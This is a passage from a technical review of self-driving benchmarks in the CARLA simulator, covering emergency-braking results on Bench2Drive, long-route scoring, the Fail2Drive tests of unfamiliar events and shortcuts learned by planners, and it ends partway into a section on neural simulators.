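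The larger dataset also removed some shortcuts. In ordinary CARLA data, most cars that stop at a red light stop behind another car, so an agent can learn to follow that car without looking at the light. The team removed the cars in front and lengthened the red phase. They also staged junctions where every direction had a green light while traffic kept crossing. This resembles the red-light event from Leaderboard 1.0, but with a steady flow of cars to avoid.

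The new handling of target points made the agent stray from its route more often, because the old agent's habit of steering towards those points had sometimes brought it back. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between learner and expert to compounding errors, which better demonstrations cannot remove. On routes averaging 12 kilometres in an unfamiliar town, the agent's driving score was only 3.5.

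### Can this expert teach caution?

An expert that brakes only once it sees a pedestrian cannot teach an agent to slow down for one who might appear. In the invented example, the adjusted PDM-Lite drives towards the van at full speed. This works at 8 m/s with 10 metres to spare, but at 50 km/h a car needs about 21 metres to stop, so an agent that imitated the late braking perfectly would still collide. Jaeger and colleagues had already run into this problem when they doubled their expert's speed, so they made it slow down near pedestrians.

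LEAD's solution is to slow down for the obstruction itself. It lowers its target speed beside dense rows of parked vehicles, whether or not there is anyone behind them. Near junctions, it estimates from the camera's point cloud how much of the view is open:

$$s_{occ} = \frac{q}{d_{max}} \cdot \frac{|P_{vis}|}{|P|}$$

Here $q$ approximates the greatest distance visible to the camera, $d_{max}$ is a fixed maximum, and the second fraction is the share of points that pass a filter for distance, height and type of object. A low score means an obstructed view. The learner can copy this caution because the parked cars and blocked views appear in its own images.

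Together, LEAD's reductions lower the target speed by at most 1.75 m/s, mostly on streets with a limit of 30 km/h. The full reduction slows a car from 30 to 23.7 km/h, which shortens its stopping distance from 9.1 to 6.4 metres by the earlier formula. If a pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead, the slower car hits them at about 16 km/h and the faster one at about 27 km/h.

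These reductions are modest, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that they are close to what a sensible human driver would do. They do not report whether TransFuser v6 learned to slow down beside parked cars. Testing this would require runs with the same parked cars but nobody behind them, like the control scenes in the ReCogDrive experiment.

How much a car should slow down depends on how often someone steps out, but the learner cannot work this out by imitation. It copies whatever margin the programmer chose. LEAD requires programmers to make such choices for many situations, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work with human drivers as the experts.

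How the expert should be limited also depends on the learner's memory. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian who walked behind a van two seconds earlier, that example would be confusing training data for TransFuser v6, which uses only the current camera images. An agent with a memory like ReasonNet's could learn from it.

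## Bench2Drive: emergency braking scored on its own

A driving score combines everything an agent does on a route, so it can rise because the agent takes corners better, even if it still hits pedestrians. Bench2Drive, on which TransFuser v6 scores 95, also measures emergency braking separately. Each route contains one event, and each event counts towards at least one of five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

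*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses short routes because long ones made agents hard to compare. In the paper's example, an agent completes 90 percent of a route three times, running no red lights on the first attempt, one on the second and two on the third. Each red light multiplies the score by 0.7, so the agent scores 90, 63 and 44.1. These few violations produce a standard deviation of almost 19 points.

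The benchmark has 44 types of event, 39 from Leaderboard 2.0 and five new ones. Each type has five routes of about 150 metres in different towns and weather, for a total of 220. Jia and colleagues also published 2 million frames of training data, so that teams could compare methods trained on the same recordings. The expert in these recordings is Think2Drive, a program with privileged information that learned to drive by reinforcement learning.

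### The twelve braking scenarios

Twelve of the 44 types count as emergency braking, which gives 60 routes. All four events described earlier are among them.

| Event | Scenarios | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery road | ControlLoss | 5 |
| Braking car | HardBreakRoute | 5 |
| Hidden pedestrian | DynamicObjectCrossing, ParkingCrossingPedestrian | 10 |
| Red-light runner | OppositeVehicleRunningRedLight | 5 |
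| Variants of these | PedestrianCrossing (nothing hides the pedestrians), VehicleTurningRoutePedestrian (during a turn), OppositeVehicleTakingPriority (no traffic lights) | 15 |
| Other events | VehicleTurningRoute (a cyclist during a turn), BlockedIntersection, ParkingCutIn, StaticCutIn | 20 |

The name "emergency braking" is a little loose for this group. ControlLoss mainly tests steering, and five of the twelve scenario types also count towards the traffic sign group. Since any infraction fails the route, an agent that stops for a pedestrian and later runs a red light is scored as failing at emergency braking. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a TransFuser++ failure that began with a mistimed turn. The car pulled out into dense traffic and hit another vehicle, and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car.

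Most studies publish one success rate for the whole group. An agent could fail all five red-light-runner routes and still score 91.7 percent.

### From 13 routes in 60 to 53

The table shows success rates in percent. The 2024 results come from Jia and colleagues and from Zimmerlin and colleagues. The later results come from a comparison in *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking |
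|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2024 result) | 14.1 | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| DriveAdapter (2024 result) | 28.8 | 26.4 | 48.8 |
| TransFuser++ (2024) | 58.8 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
| HiP-AD (2025) | 50.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| SimLingo (2025) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 88.3 |
| GeRo (2026) | 40.1 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| CLEAR (2026) | 57.5 | 66.7 | 85.0 |
| PDM-Lite, the expert | 88.8 | 93.3 | 98.3 |

In the first results, from June 2024, UniAD passed 13 of the 60 braking routes, and the best agent, a version of TCP, passed 31. By December TransFuser++ passed 50, and progress since then has been slow. SimLingo, which builds on a small vision-language model, passed 53, compared with 59 for the expert.

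Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute the 2024 jump partly to a better expert, since the earlier agents had copied Think2Drive and their agent, TransFuser++, copied PDM-Lite. But TransFuser++ also trained on more data, at least 337,000 frames compared with roughly 140,000 (from 950 clips) for the earlier agents, and it averaged the predictions of three networks.

Better perception alone probably wouldn't have produced such a jump. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested planners that read the exact positions of all road users from the simulator and learned from the same 950 clips. The best, PLUTO, passed only 35.9 percent of the 220 routes, while TransFuser++ passed 67.3 percent using its sensors. Replacing the exact scene data with features from VAD's cameras lowered PLUTO's driving score only from 64.7 to 61.4. Giving VAD exact data raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8. VAD gained more, about 12 points,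 from changes to how it learned to plan, such as predicting positions directly instead of the steps between them.

Slow driving is another possible explanation, given how much it helped agents on Leaderboard 1.0. Bench2Drive includes a separate efficiency figure, the car's speed as a percentage of the speed of nearby traffic. In the first results, DriveAdapter drove at 70 percent and UniAD at 129, so some of DriveAdapter's advantage in braking may have come from caution. That can't explain the later scores. SimLingo drove at 259 percent and HiP-AD at 203, and both braked far more successfully than DriveAdapter. (Nearby traffic is often slow or stationary, so these figures don't mean that the agents were speeding.)

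### What sixty routes can settle

If the 60 routes are a sample of all the braking situations that CARLA could stage, the 95 percent margin on TransFuser++'s result is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{60}} \approx 0.094$$

or 9 percentage points either way. SimLingo's lead of three routes is well within it. For two agents with success rates around 83 percent, a difference would have to reach about 13 points to be convincing if their results were independent. They drive the same routes, so a comparison route by route could detect smaller differences, but a group average doesn't allow one.

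TransFuser++ scores 35 points above DriveAdapter and 15 below the expert. Both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of routes. The data for any single event are very limited, however. An agent that passes four of the five red-light-runner routes could have a true success rate from about 38 to 96 percent.

Random variation between training runs adds to this, as it did for the 2019 agents, though the spread now seems much smaller. The three trained copies of TransFuser v6 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in overall success.

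### Why merging is harder than braking

Most of the current agents in the table do much better at braking than at merging. SimLingo passes 88 percent of the braking routes but only 54 percent of the 80 merging routes. In many braking scenarios, the agent can safely stop and wait for the hazard to clear, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. An agent that has to merge can't wait indefinitely, so it has to judge the speed of approaching cars and commit to a gap.

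Getting back into lane is a separate difficulty in overtaking. On a two-way road with a construction site, TransFuser++ often waited for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pulled out correctly. But once the traffic cones had left the camera image, it planned to stay in the wrong lane, although the LiDAR still detected them, and it often hit an oncoming car. An agent that remembered the cones for a few seconds might have avoided this.

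*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that missed emergency stops are no longer the main problem. It adds components to an end-to-end driving model called AutoMoT without changing the model's network. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, 18 of them chosen because AutoMoT did badly there, AutoMoT alone passed 39. Adding extra perception and a filter that checks each command for safety raised this only to 41. The full system, which also has programmed skills for timing a merge or getting round an obstacle, passed 60. The filter may have been weak, but if late braking had caused most of AutoMoT's 23 failures, a reasonable filter should have prevented more than two of them.

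### A controller that overrules the agent

Some of the early scores depend on software outside the agent. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the agent's steering and aims at the next target point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames.

They switched this off and repeated the tests on a subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer passed any route. VAD's score stayed at about 52. They also tested a car with no sensors that drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target point. It scored 48.6 and passed two of the ten routes, while UniAD and VAD had each passed three under the default rules.

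The override affects steering but not braking, so it distorts emergency braking scores less than overtaking scores. It can still cancel a swerve around a pedestrian. TransFuser++ has its own controller, so its 83.3 percent shouldn't depend on this fault, but UniAD's 21.7 percent may partly depend on it.

Bench2Drive's comfort score is no better at measuring how harshly an agent brakes. Jia and colleagues divided each drive into one-second pieces so that one justified hard stop wouldn't spoil the whole result. But every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. Across eight agents, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent stationary.

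### How a score of 84 became a score of 5

TransFuser++ scored 84.2 on Bench2Drive in 2024, but 5.2 to 5.6 on the secret long routes of Leaderboard 2.0, where the best entry, CarLLaVA, scored 6.9. Most of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from the old scoring formula, which multiplied penalties together on long routes with around 100 events each.

Suppose an agent handles 95 percent of events perfectly and hits a vehicle in the other 5 percent, at a factor of 0.6 each time. On routes with one event, its average score is 98. On a route with 100 independent events, its expected infraction score is

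$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.4)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

so it scores about 13 even if it always reaches the finish. It would complete a route without any collision only 0.6 percent of the time. Under the formula introduced with version 2.1, the same driving gives an infraction score of about 0.25.

TransFuser++ was less reliable than this hypothetical agent. On the 400 short routes in Town13, each with one event, its average infraction score was 0.86. The long validation routes in the same town have about eight events per kilometre, so at that rate the score would be multiplied by 0.86^8, or 0.30, every kilometre. The team's estimate of this factor from the long routes was 0.43. The two figures come from different versions of the agent, but they are not evidence that TransFuser++ handled each event worse on long routes.

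Incomplete routes account for the rest. With early stopping, TransFuser++ drove only 11 to 12 percent of the distance on the secret routes. Its infraction score there was about 0.47, and multiplying that by 11.8 percent route completion gives a score of about 5.5.

### Long routes in 2026

Longest6 v2 is an easier test than the secret routes, with 5 to 21 events of seven types on each route. Nguyen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report these driving scores:

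| Agent | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | 83.5 | 23 |
| AutoMoT | 89.7 | 25 |
| SimLingo with ROSE-Drive | 95.2 | 47 |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 97.7 | 52 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 62 |
| PDM-Lite, the expert | 97.0 | 73 |

A good score on short routes does not guarantee a good score on long ones. HiP-AD scores slightly higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive, but only a third of SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues point out that HiP-AD's training data were optimised for Bench2Drive.

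TransFuser v6 scores 95.2 on Bench2Drive but still fails 13.2 percent of the routes. It loses an average of 4.8 points over all the routes, or about 36 points per failed route, which is close to the penalty for one collision with a vehicle. On a route with 20 events, an agent that failed each event at that rate would have a 6 percent chance of making no mistake.

The ROSE-Drive results need some care because the developers used some Bench2Drive routes to find and correct failures. On the Bench2Drive routes they set aside, AutoMoT scored 97.6 alone and 97.9 with the added skills. Longest6 v2 is better evidence because they used none of it during development. AutoMoT's score there doubled without any change to its network. The whole system improved, but much of the gain comes from programmed skills rather than imitation.

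The hardest public test is still the set of 12-kilometre routes in Town13. TransFuser v6, which was not trained in that town, completes 39.7 percent of the distance and scores 3.5 under the old formula. The formula partly explains the low score, since even the expert gets only 36.3. With the per-kilometre penalty that Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed, the agent still scores only 4.0, while the expert scores 58.5.

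### Is imitation the limit?

Jia and colleagues suggested two reasons why the first agents did badly at merging, overtaking and braking: too few frames show the interaction itself, and copying an expert's path may not teach an agent the reasoning behind it. TransFuser++ then raised emergency braking to 83 percent by imitation alone, so the second reason can't have been what held agents below 50 percent, though it might still explain the remaining failures.

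CLEAR tests this more directly. Shi and colleagues first trained an agent much like SimLingo by imitation, using SimLingo's data. They then froze its vision and language networks and used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network that adjusts the planned path and speed. The added network earns reward for progress along the route and loses it for infractions, and a collision ends the attempt. The training ran on 64 copies of CARLA and used 100 million samples.

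The table compares SimLingo with the version of CLEAR that uses the same language model. The abilities and overall success are in percent, and the last row gives driving scores.

| Measure | SimLingo, imitation only | CLEAR, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 54.0 | 56.8 |
| Overtaking | 57.0 | 66.0 |
| Emergency braking | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Giving way | 53.3 | 69.0 |
| Traffic signs | 82.5 | 67.9 |
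| Overall success, Bench2Drive | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Driving score, Longest6 v2 | 13.1 | 37.4 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the score on long routes but did not improve emergency braking, where the drop of about three routes could be chance. Covariate shift is a likely reason for the difference, because it has little time to build up in 150 metres and matters more on long routes. Training in situations that its own driving produced would therefore have helped CLEAR more on the long routes.

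A newer language model gave a similar gain, from 18.4 to 39.9. The amount of practice mattered a great deal, as an agent trained with 10 million samples and smaller batches scored 12.7, worse than before reinforcement learning. CLEAR also had far more driving experience than its imitation-only counterpart, and on additional routes. Shi and colleagues did not test an agent that put the same effort into collecting an expert's corrections, as in DAgger, so the gain may come from practising in the simulator rather than from learning by reward.

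Imitation-only agents can still do better overall. The camera-only version of TransFuser v6 passes 79.5 percent of Bench2Drive routes, while the best version of CLEAR passes 69.5 percent. TransFuser v6 was trained on 73 hours of driving, about a third of the roughly 215 hours used in CLEAR's imitation stage. But its cameras cover all directions, while CLEAR has a single front camera. Adding LiDAR to TransFuser v6 raised its success rate to 85.6 percent, so sensors account for part of such differences.

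Their long-route scores are harder to compare. On Longest6 v2, Nguyen and colleagues report 22 points and 70 percent route completion for SimLingo, while Shi and colleagues report 13 points and 20 percent. The two teams evidently ran the test differently, and CLEAR might score higher under the conditions Nguyen and colleagues used.

Training entirely by reinforcement has not produced better braking so far. Raw2Drive, which is trained this way on raw sensor data, passes 60 percent of the braking routes. Even among experts with privileged information, the rule-based PDM-Lite passes 92.3 percent of Bench2Drive routes, while Think2Drive, trained by reinforcement, passes 85.4 percent. Imitation doesn't seem to limit emergency braking on short routes, but CLEAR's results on long routes are a good reason to let agents practise on their own mistakes. Fine-tuning TransFuser v6 as CLEAR does would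 be a more informative test, because it would start from a much stronger imitator.

### Familiar towns and familiar events

The main criticism of Bench2Drive is that its official training data cover the same towns and all 44 event types used in the test. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore call it a "training" benchmark, in contrast to Town13 validation, where agents must not train on the test town.

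Training in a town can greatly improve an agent's score there. When Nguyen and colleagues added Town13 to the training data of TransFuser v6, the agent's normalised score on the long routes there rose from 4.0 to 14.7. The effect may be smaller for single events. TransFuser++ scored about 85 on the short Town13 routes without having trained in that town, close to its 84 on Bench2Drive, though the two tests contain different mixes of events.

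Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive replaced all 220 routes, so comparing results across versions can help show whether agents had overfitted to the old ones. In the results that Huang and colleagues compiled, SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3 to 70.5 percent and TransFuser++'s from 67.3 to 70.0. AutoMoT's fell from 75.5 to 66.4, a drop slightly larger than chance would easily explain. These results show no general sign that agents had memorised the old routes. But the new routes use the same 44 event types, so an agent that has learned to brake for one particular arrangement of a parked van and a pedestrian could pass both versions.

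## Fail2Drive (2026): the same road with an unfamiliar event

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether agents have memorised particular events by keeping the road the same and changing the event. The CARLA benchmark has 100 pairs of routes in Town13, and the routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout, starting positions and traffic. The familiar route uses only what standard CARLA provides, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The changed route differs in one thing, for instance replacing the pedestrian with a deer. The changes come from 17 new classes of event, and teams may not train on any of them.

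### What a pair can show

In one of the new classes, the car ahead brakes hard with its brake lights off. The familiar route has the same street, traffic and braking, but the lights work. If an agent stops in time on the familiar route but hits the car on the changed one, the unlit brake lights are the likely cause. If the streets also differed, a bend or a shadow could explain the crash just as well. Chance can still affect the result, so Gerstenecker and colleagues tested each agent with three random seeds.

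They also needed to know that a good driver could pass the changed routes, so they extended PDM-Lite, the expert that TransFuser++ learned from, to handle the new events. Its success rate was 97.0 percent on the familiar routes and 95.3 percent on the changed ones, so nearly all the routes can be passed. But its programmers knew the new events in advance and, as with the expert in KING, its success doesn't prove that a camera would reveal each danger in time.

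The 17 classes fall into four groups, and what the familiar route contains differs between them:

| Group | New events | Familiar route |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Animal crossing, pedestrian behind an unfamiliar object, braking car without lights, ordinary car that takes the right of way, partly covered stop sign | The same event in its usual form |
| Steering | Parked car at an odd angle, construction site with parts missing or replaced, unfamiliar obstacle | The usual parked car or construction site |
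| New behaviour | Road blocked completely, wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, pedestrian crossing beside a construction site | An empty road, or the construction site without the pedestrian |
| Distractions | Construction beside the road or in the opposite lane, printed picture of a child or a red light, object that leaves room to pass, crowd on the sidewalk | The same route without the distraction |

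In the new-behaviour group, a lower score on the changed route partly reflects the greater difficulty of the task. Even an agent that had practised on blocked roads would probably do better on an empty street. Scores in the braking and steering groups better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

### How far success falls

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, two of which have not appeared earlier in this report. Orion plans with the help of a large language model. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position, size, speed and type of nearby objects from the simulator instead of using cameras or LiDAR. The table shows success rates in percent.

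| Model | Familiar | Changed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Extended PDM-Lite, the expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

On average, the seven models' success rates fell by 15 percentage points, or 22.8 percent relative to each model's starting rate.

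If the two sets of 100 routes are treated as independent samples, a drop has to reach about 13 points to be convincing. The drops for SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 are well above that threshold, and HiP-AD's is just above it. The drops for the three weakest models are below the threshold, but all seven models did worse.

PlanT 2.0 scored highest of the learned models on the familiar routes, but TransFuser++, which uses only a camera and LiDAR, outscored it on the changed ones. Poor perception can't explain PlanT 2.0's drop, because the simulator gave it the objects' positions. An unfamiliar town can't explain the drop either, because almost 40 percent of the model's training data came from Town13.

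### Sudden stops carry over better than steering

To compare the four groups, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the driving score $DS$ and the success rate $SR$ into a harmonic mean:

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An agent that finishes every route but hits one car each time has a driving score of 60, a success rate of zero and therefore a harmonic mean of zero.

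The next table shows the relative change in this measure for the four models that did well on the familiar routes. Percentages for the weaker models mean little because their starting scores were so low. UniAD's steering result, for example, rose by 84 percent, but only from about 7 to 13.

| Model | Braking | Steering | New behaviour | Distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% | +4.1% |
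| SimLingo | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% | −13.7% |
| Average | −7.2% | −33.6% | −53.6% | −4.4% |

The braking group contains unfamiliar versions of the braking car, the hidden pedestrian and the red-light runner. Nothing in Fail2Drive resembles the slippery road. A loss of only 7.2 percent suggests that the agents' emergency braking, which scores highly on Bench2Drive, doesn't depend entirely on particular CARLA pedestrians and cars. General caution probably doesn't explain the small loss, because an agent that stopped for everything would have done badly on the routes with distractions. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 did drive about 10 percent more slowly on those routes, though the other two agents kept their speed.

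PlanT's small loss is weaker evidence than the other agents' losses. Some of the changes did not alter its input, a list of objects that includes neither brake lights nor the texture of a stop sign.

Braking is still unreliable in some classes. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, roughly human legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to label a deer as a pedestrian, with the bounding box around its legs, and so braked for it. Partly covered stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of cases. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises but which is much less dangerous than not stopping.

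Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate results for the car without brake lights or for the pedestrian behind an unfamiliar object. If the five braking classes have similar numbers of routes, complete failure in one class would have lowered the group's score by roughly a fifth, so none of the four models is likely to have failed a whole class. A drop of about a third in a single class could still go unnoticed in the average.

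### The red-light runner was an ambulance

In standard CARLA, the vehicle that runs the red light or ignores the right of way is always an emergency vehicle. Agents trained on these events can therefore learn to yield to emergency vehicles instead of to any car that is not slowing down. An agent can likewise pass the red-light-runner routes in Bench2Drive by recognising the emergency vehicle.

Fail2Drive replaces the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car. With this change, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, although the car's path and the danger were the same. PlanT's input marks emergency vehicles as a separate type of object, which makes the shortcut of relying on vehicle type especially easy to learn. This matters for road safety because an ordinary driver who runs a red light doesn't give the warning that an emergency vehicle does.

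### Roads that stay blocked

The agents did far worse when they had to stop for an obstacle that did not move away quickly. In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds after the agent arrives, and the agent only has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent of its score here and TransFuser++ lost 26.7 percent. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

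A likely reason is that the obstacles in the training data always left a way past, so the expert never showed the agent how to wait in front of one. A crossing pedestrian or a braking car looks much more like something the expert did stop for. An agent has to learn to brake for an object as well as detect it, and in this situation TransFuser++ had learned only to detect it.

The most extreme version is a wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall is covered with a full-size photograph of a road. All four stronger models fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle there. In another case, it detected that something was in the way, tried to change lanes and hit the wall.

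A convincing picture can't fully explain the failures, because a printed road doesn't change what TransFuser++'s LiDAR measures, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images. No model passed the remaining case either. The models seem to lack a general rule against driving into occupied space. The test doesn't show how fast each car was going when it failed, because a harmonic mean of zero means only that no run succeeded.

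When pedestrians walk along the lane, the agent should follow them at a distance or overtake safely. SimLingo slowed down but came too close and hit them when they paused. It collided in 87 percent of cases, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. Its written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. The agent had learned from its training data to follow vehicles and to stop for crossing pedestrians, but it had not learned to follow pedestrians. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake the group, with mixed results.

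### Cones without a sign, and a sign without cones

It is hard to test why a sensor-based agent acts as it does, because moving even one traffic cone requires new images and LiDAR points. With PlanT 2.0, a researcher can remove a cone by deleting one entry from a list. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) used such edits to look for shortcuts. They trained the planner on about 500,000 frames of PDM-Lite's driving, then changed one feature of a scene at a time and compared the plans.

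| Change to the scene | PlanT's plan | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane or beside the road | Swerves as if it blocked the lane | The layout itself triggers the swerve |
| Cones removed, large warning sign left in the lane | Drives straight on | The cones alone predicted the expert's swerve |
| Ego vehicle moved closer to the obstacle | Changes lane too gradually and hits it | The expert's lane changes were nearly identical |
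| Ego vehicle turned 10 to 15 degrees towards the next lane | Speeds up despite oncoming traffic | The expert turned out only when the road was clear |
| Ego vehicle placed within 6 metres of a parked car that will pull out | Drives at 36 km/h | The training data held no late cut-ins |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 120 km/h near a crossing pedestrian | Stops closer to the pedestrian | The limit serves as a clue to the car's own speed |

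When a parked car pulls out, an early reaction can cause a collision. PlanT can recognise the event in advance because CARLA uses this arrangement of parked cars nowhere else, and it brakes before anything has moved. The parked car's start time depends on the ego vehicle's speed, so early braking delays the event. PlanT ends up closer to the parked car than the expert ever was, accelerates, and collides when the car pulls out.

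The last row of the table concerns emergency braking. PlanT doesn't take the car's speed as an input, because adding it made the driving worse through the causal confusion described earlier. It uses the speed limit instead. When the limit is high, the planner appears to plan for a fast car with a long stopping distance. A slow-moving car may then stop braking, or even accelerate, to match that plan.

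Most of these tests compared plans without letting the car drive. Fail2Drive repeated the construction test in a closed loop, and PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were missing. PlanT also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would have been.

Other agents relied on different cues at the same construction site. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the warning sign was missing, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned the site's typical LiDAR pattern. This is plausible but rests on little evidence, because each variant has few routes, TransFuser++ usually failed even at the complete site, and the two agents differ in much more than LiDAR.

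The four models scored between 11 and 23 with completely unfamiliar obstacles, even when the object was large and clearly visible to both camera and LiDAR. Cars parked at odd angles were easier. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted that these cars were parked at CARLA's usual angle, but TransFuser++ sometimes drove around them anyway.

A low steering score alone doesn't show whether an agent drove straight at the obstacle or clipped it while trying to pass. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) raises this objection to both Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive. It proposes changing one measured quantity, such as the width of a gap, in steps and recording separately whether the agent attempts the manoeuvre and whether it avoids contact. A Fail2Drive pair has only two steps, so it can show that a change matters but not how large a change the agent tolerates.

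Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the shortcuts mainly on the training data, which contain few kinds of obstacle and an expert that always reacts the same way. They propose more varied events, larger safety margins and less predictable demonstrations, but they did not test this explanation by retraining PlanT 2.0 on such data. Some of the faults may be specific to CARLA's scripts.

Both papers limit their claims to simulation. In the Fail2Drive paper, Gerstenecker and colleagues describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and they accept that no list of rare events can be complete. "Necessary" is debatable, since an agent trained on real recordings might fail in CARLA only because the simulator's images look artificial.

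### Later results

Newer agents have raised the scores on both halves of the benchmark. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list these success rates in percent:

| Agent | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 |

TransFuser v6, which learned from the LEAD expert, has a pass rate 10 points higher than TransFuser++ on the changed routes and 15 points higher on the familiar ones, so its gap between the two is wider. BridgeDrive, which builds on a version of TransFuser v6, still passes 20 points fewer of the changed routes than of the familiar ones. A better teacher and better planning help with unfamiliar events, but these remain harder than familiar ones. BLUE adds a small network to SimLingo to determine when written reasoning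 is worth generating, and its gap is about as large as SimLingo's.

Training an agent on its own mistakes also helps. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained an agent on situations that its own driving had produced, and the agent's success rate on the changed routes was about 8 points above SimLingo's. The agent slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, even though its training events included none, while SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The paper hypothesizes that the agent learned a broader habit of slowing down when something obstructs its path.

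The largest gains come from software around the learned driver. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each planned path against a separate list of detected objects and rejects unsafe ones. A language model then picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left, and the program checks that path too. This raised success on the changed routes from 75.0 to 85.3 percent for BridgeDrive and from 52.7 to 81.0 percent for SparseDriveV2, a camera-based planner.

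Adding the parts one by one to SparseDriveV2 shows what braking can and can't achieve. These figures are averages over familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks, braking if a path fails | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
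| The same, with exact objects from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Braking whenever a path looked unsafe removed almost four fifths of the collisions but lowered the success rate, because the car often stopped and never finished. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but caused some new collisions. Exact object data raised the success rate further. Explicit collision rules could use this data in situations where PlanT 2.0, a planner trained by imitation, had not learned to use it.

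These results don't yet demonstrate a working emergency system, because CARLA pauses while the language model chooses a manoeuvre. That choice typically took 4.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h would travel 35 metres. The developers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the improvement doesn't come from the checks alone.

ROSE-Drive, the system of programmed skills from the previous section, has the highest scores so far. Huang and colleagues report that, with BridgeDrive as its driver, it had a success rate of 96.5 percent over both halves, which means at least 93 percent on the changed routes. But they had already used Fail2Drive runs to revise the skills, so those events were no longer unfamiliar to the system as a whole, even though the networks had not trained on them. An earlier version, which they froze before any such revision, is a fairer test.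 It raised AutoMoT's success rate over both halves from 64.0 to 82.0 percent and SimLingo's from 67.2 to 80.0 percent.

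## Collision tests in simulators built from real camera recordings

Most of the crashes described so far happened in CARLA, where a game engine draws the streets and scripts control the dangerous road users. The failures could be specific to CARLA's graphics, its scripts or the programs that serve as experts there. Neural simulators can help check this, because they rebuild real streets from camera recordings and can test planners that learned from human drivers.

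### How a recording becomes a simulator

A recording shows a street only from the positions the recording car passed through. If the planner under test brakes earlier than the human driver did, the next picture has to show the street from further back, where no camera was at that moment. A neural simulator renders this picture from a three-dimensional model of the street.

Some simulators use a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and opacity of any point in space. Others use Gaussian splatting, which stores the street as millions of soft, partly transparent blobs. Both methods colour a pixel by following the line of sight from the camera into the scene:

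$$\mathbf{C} = \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

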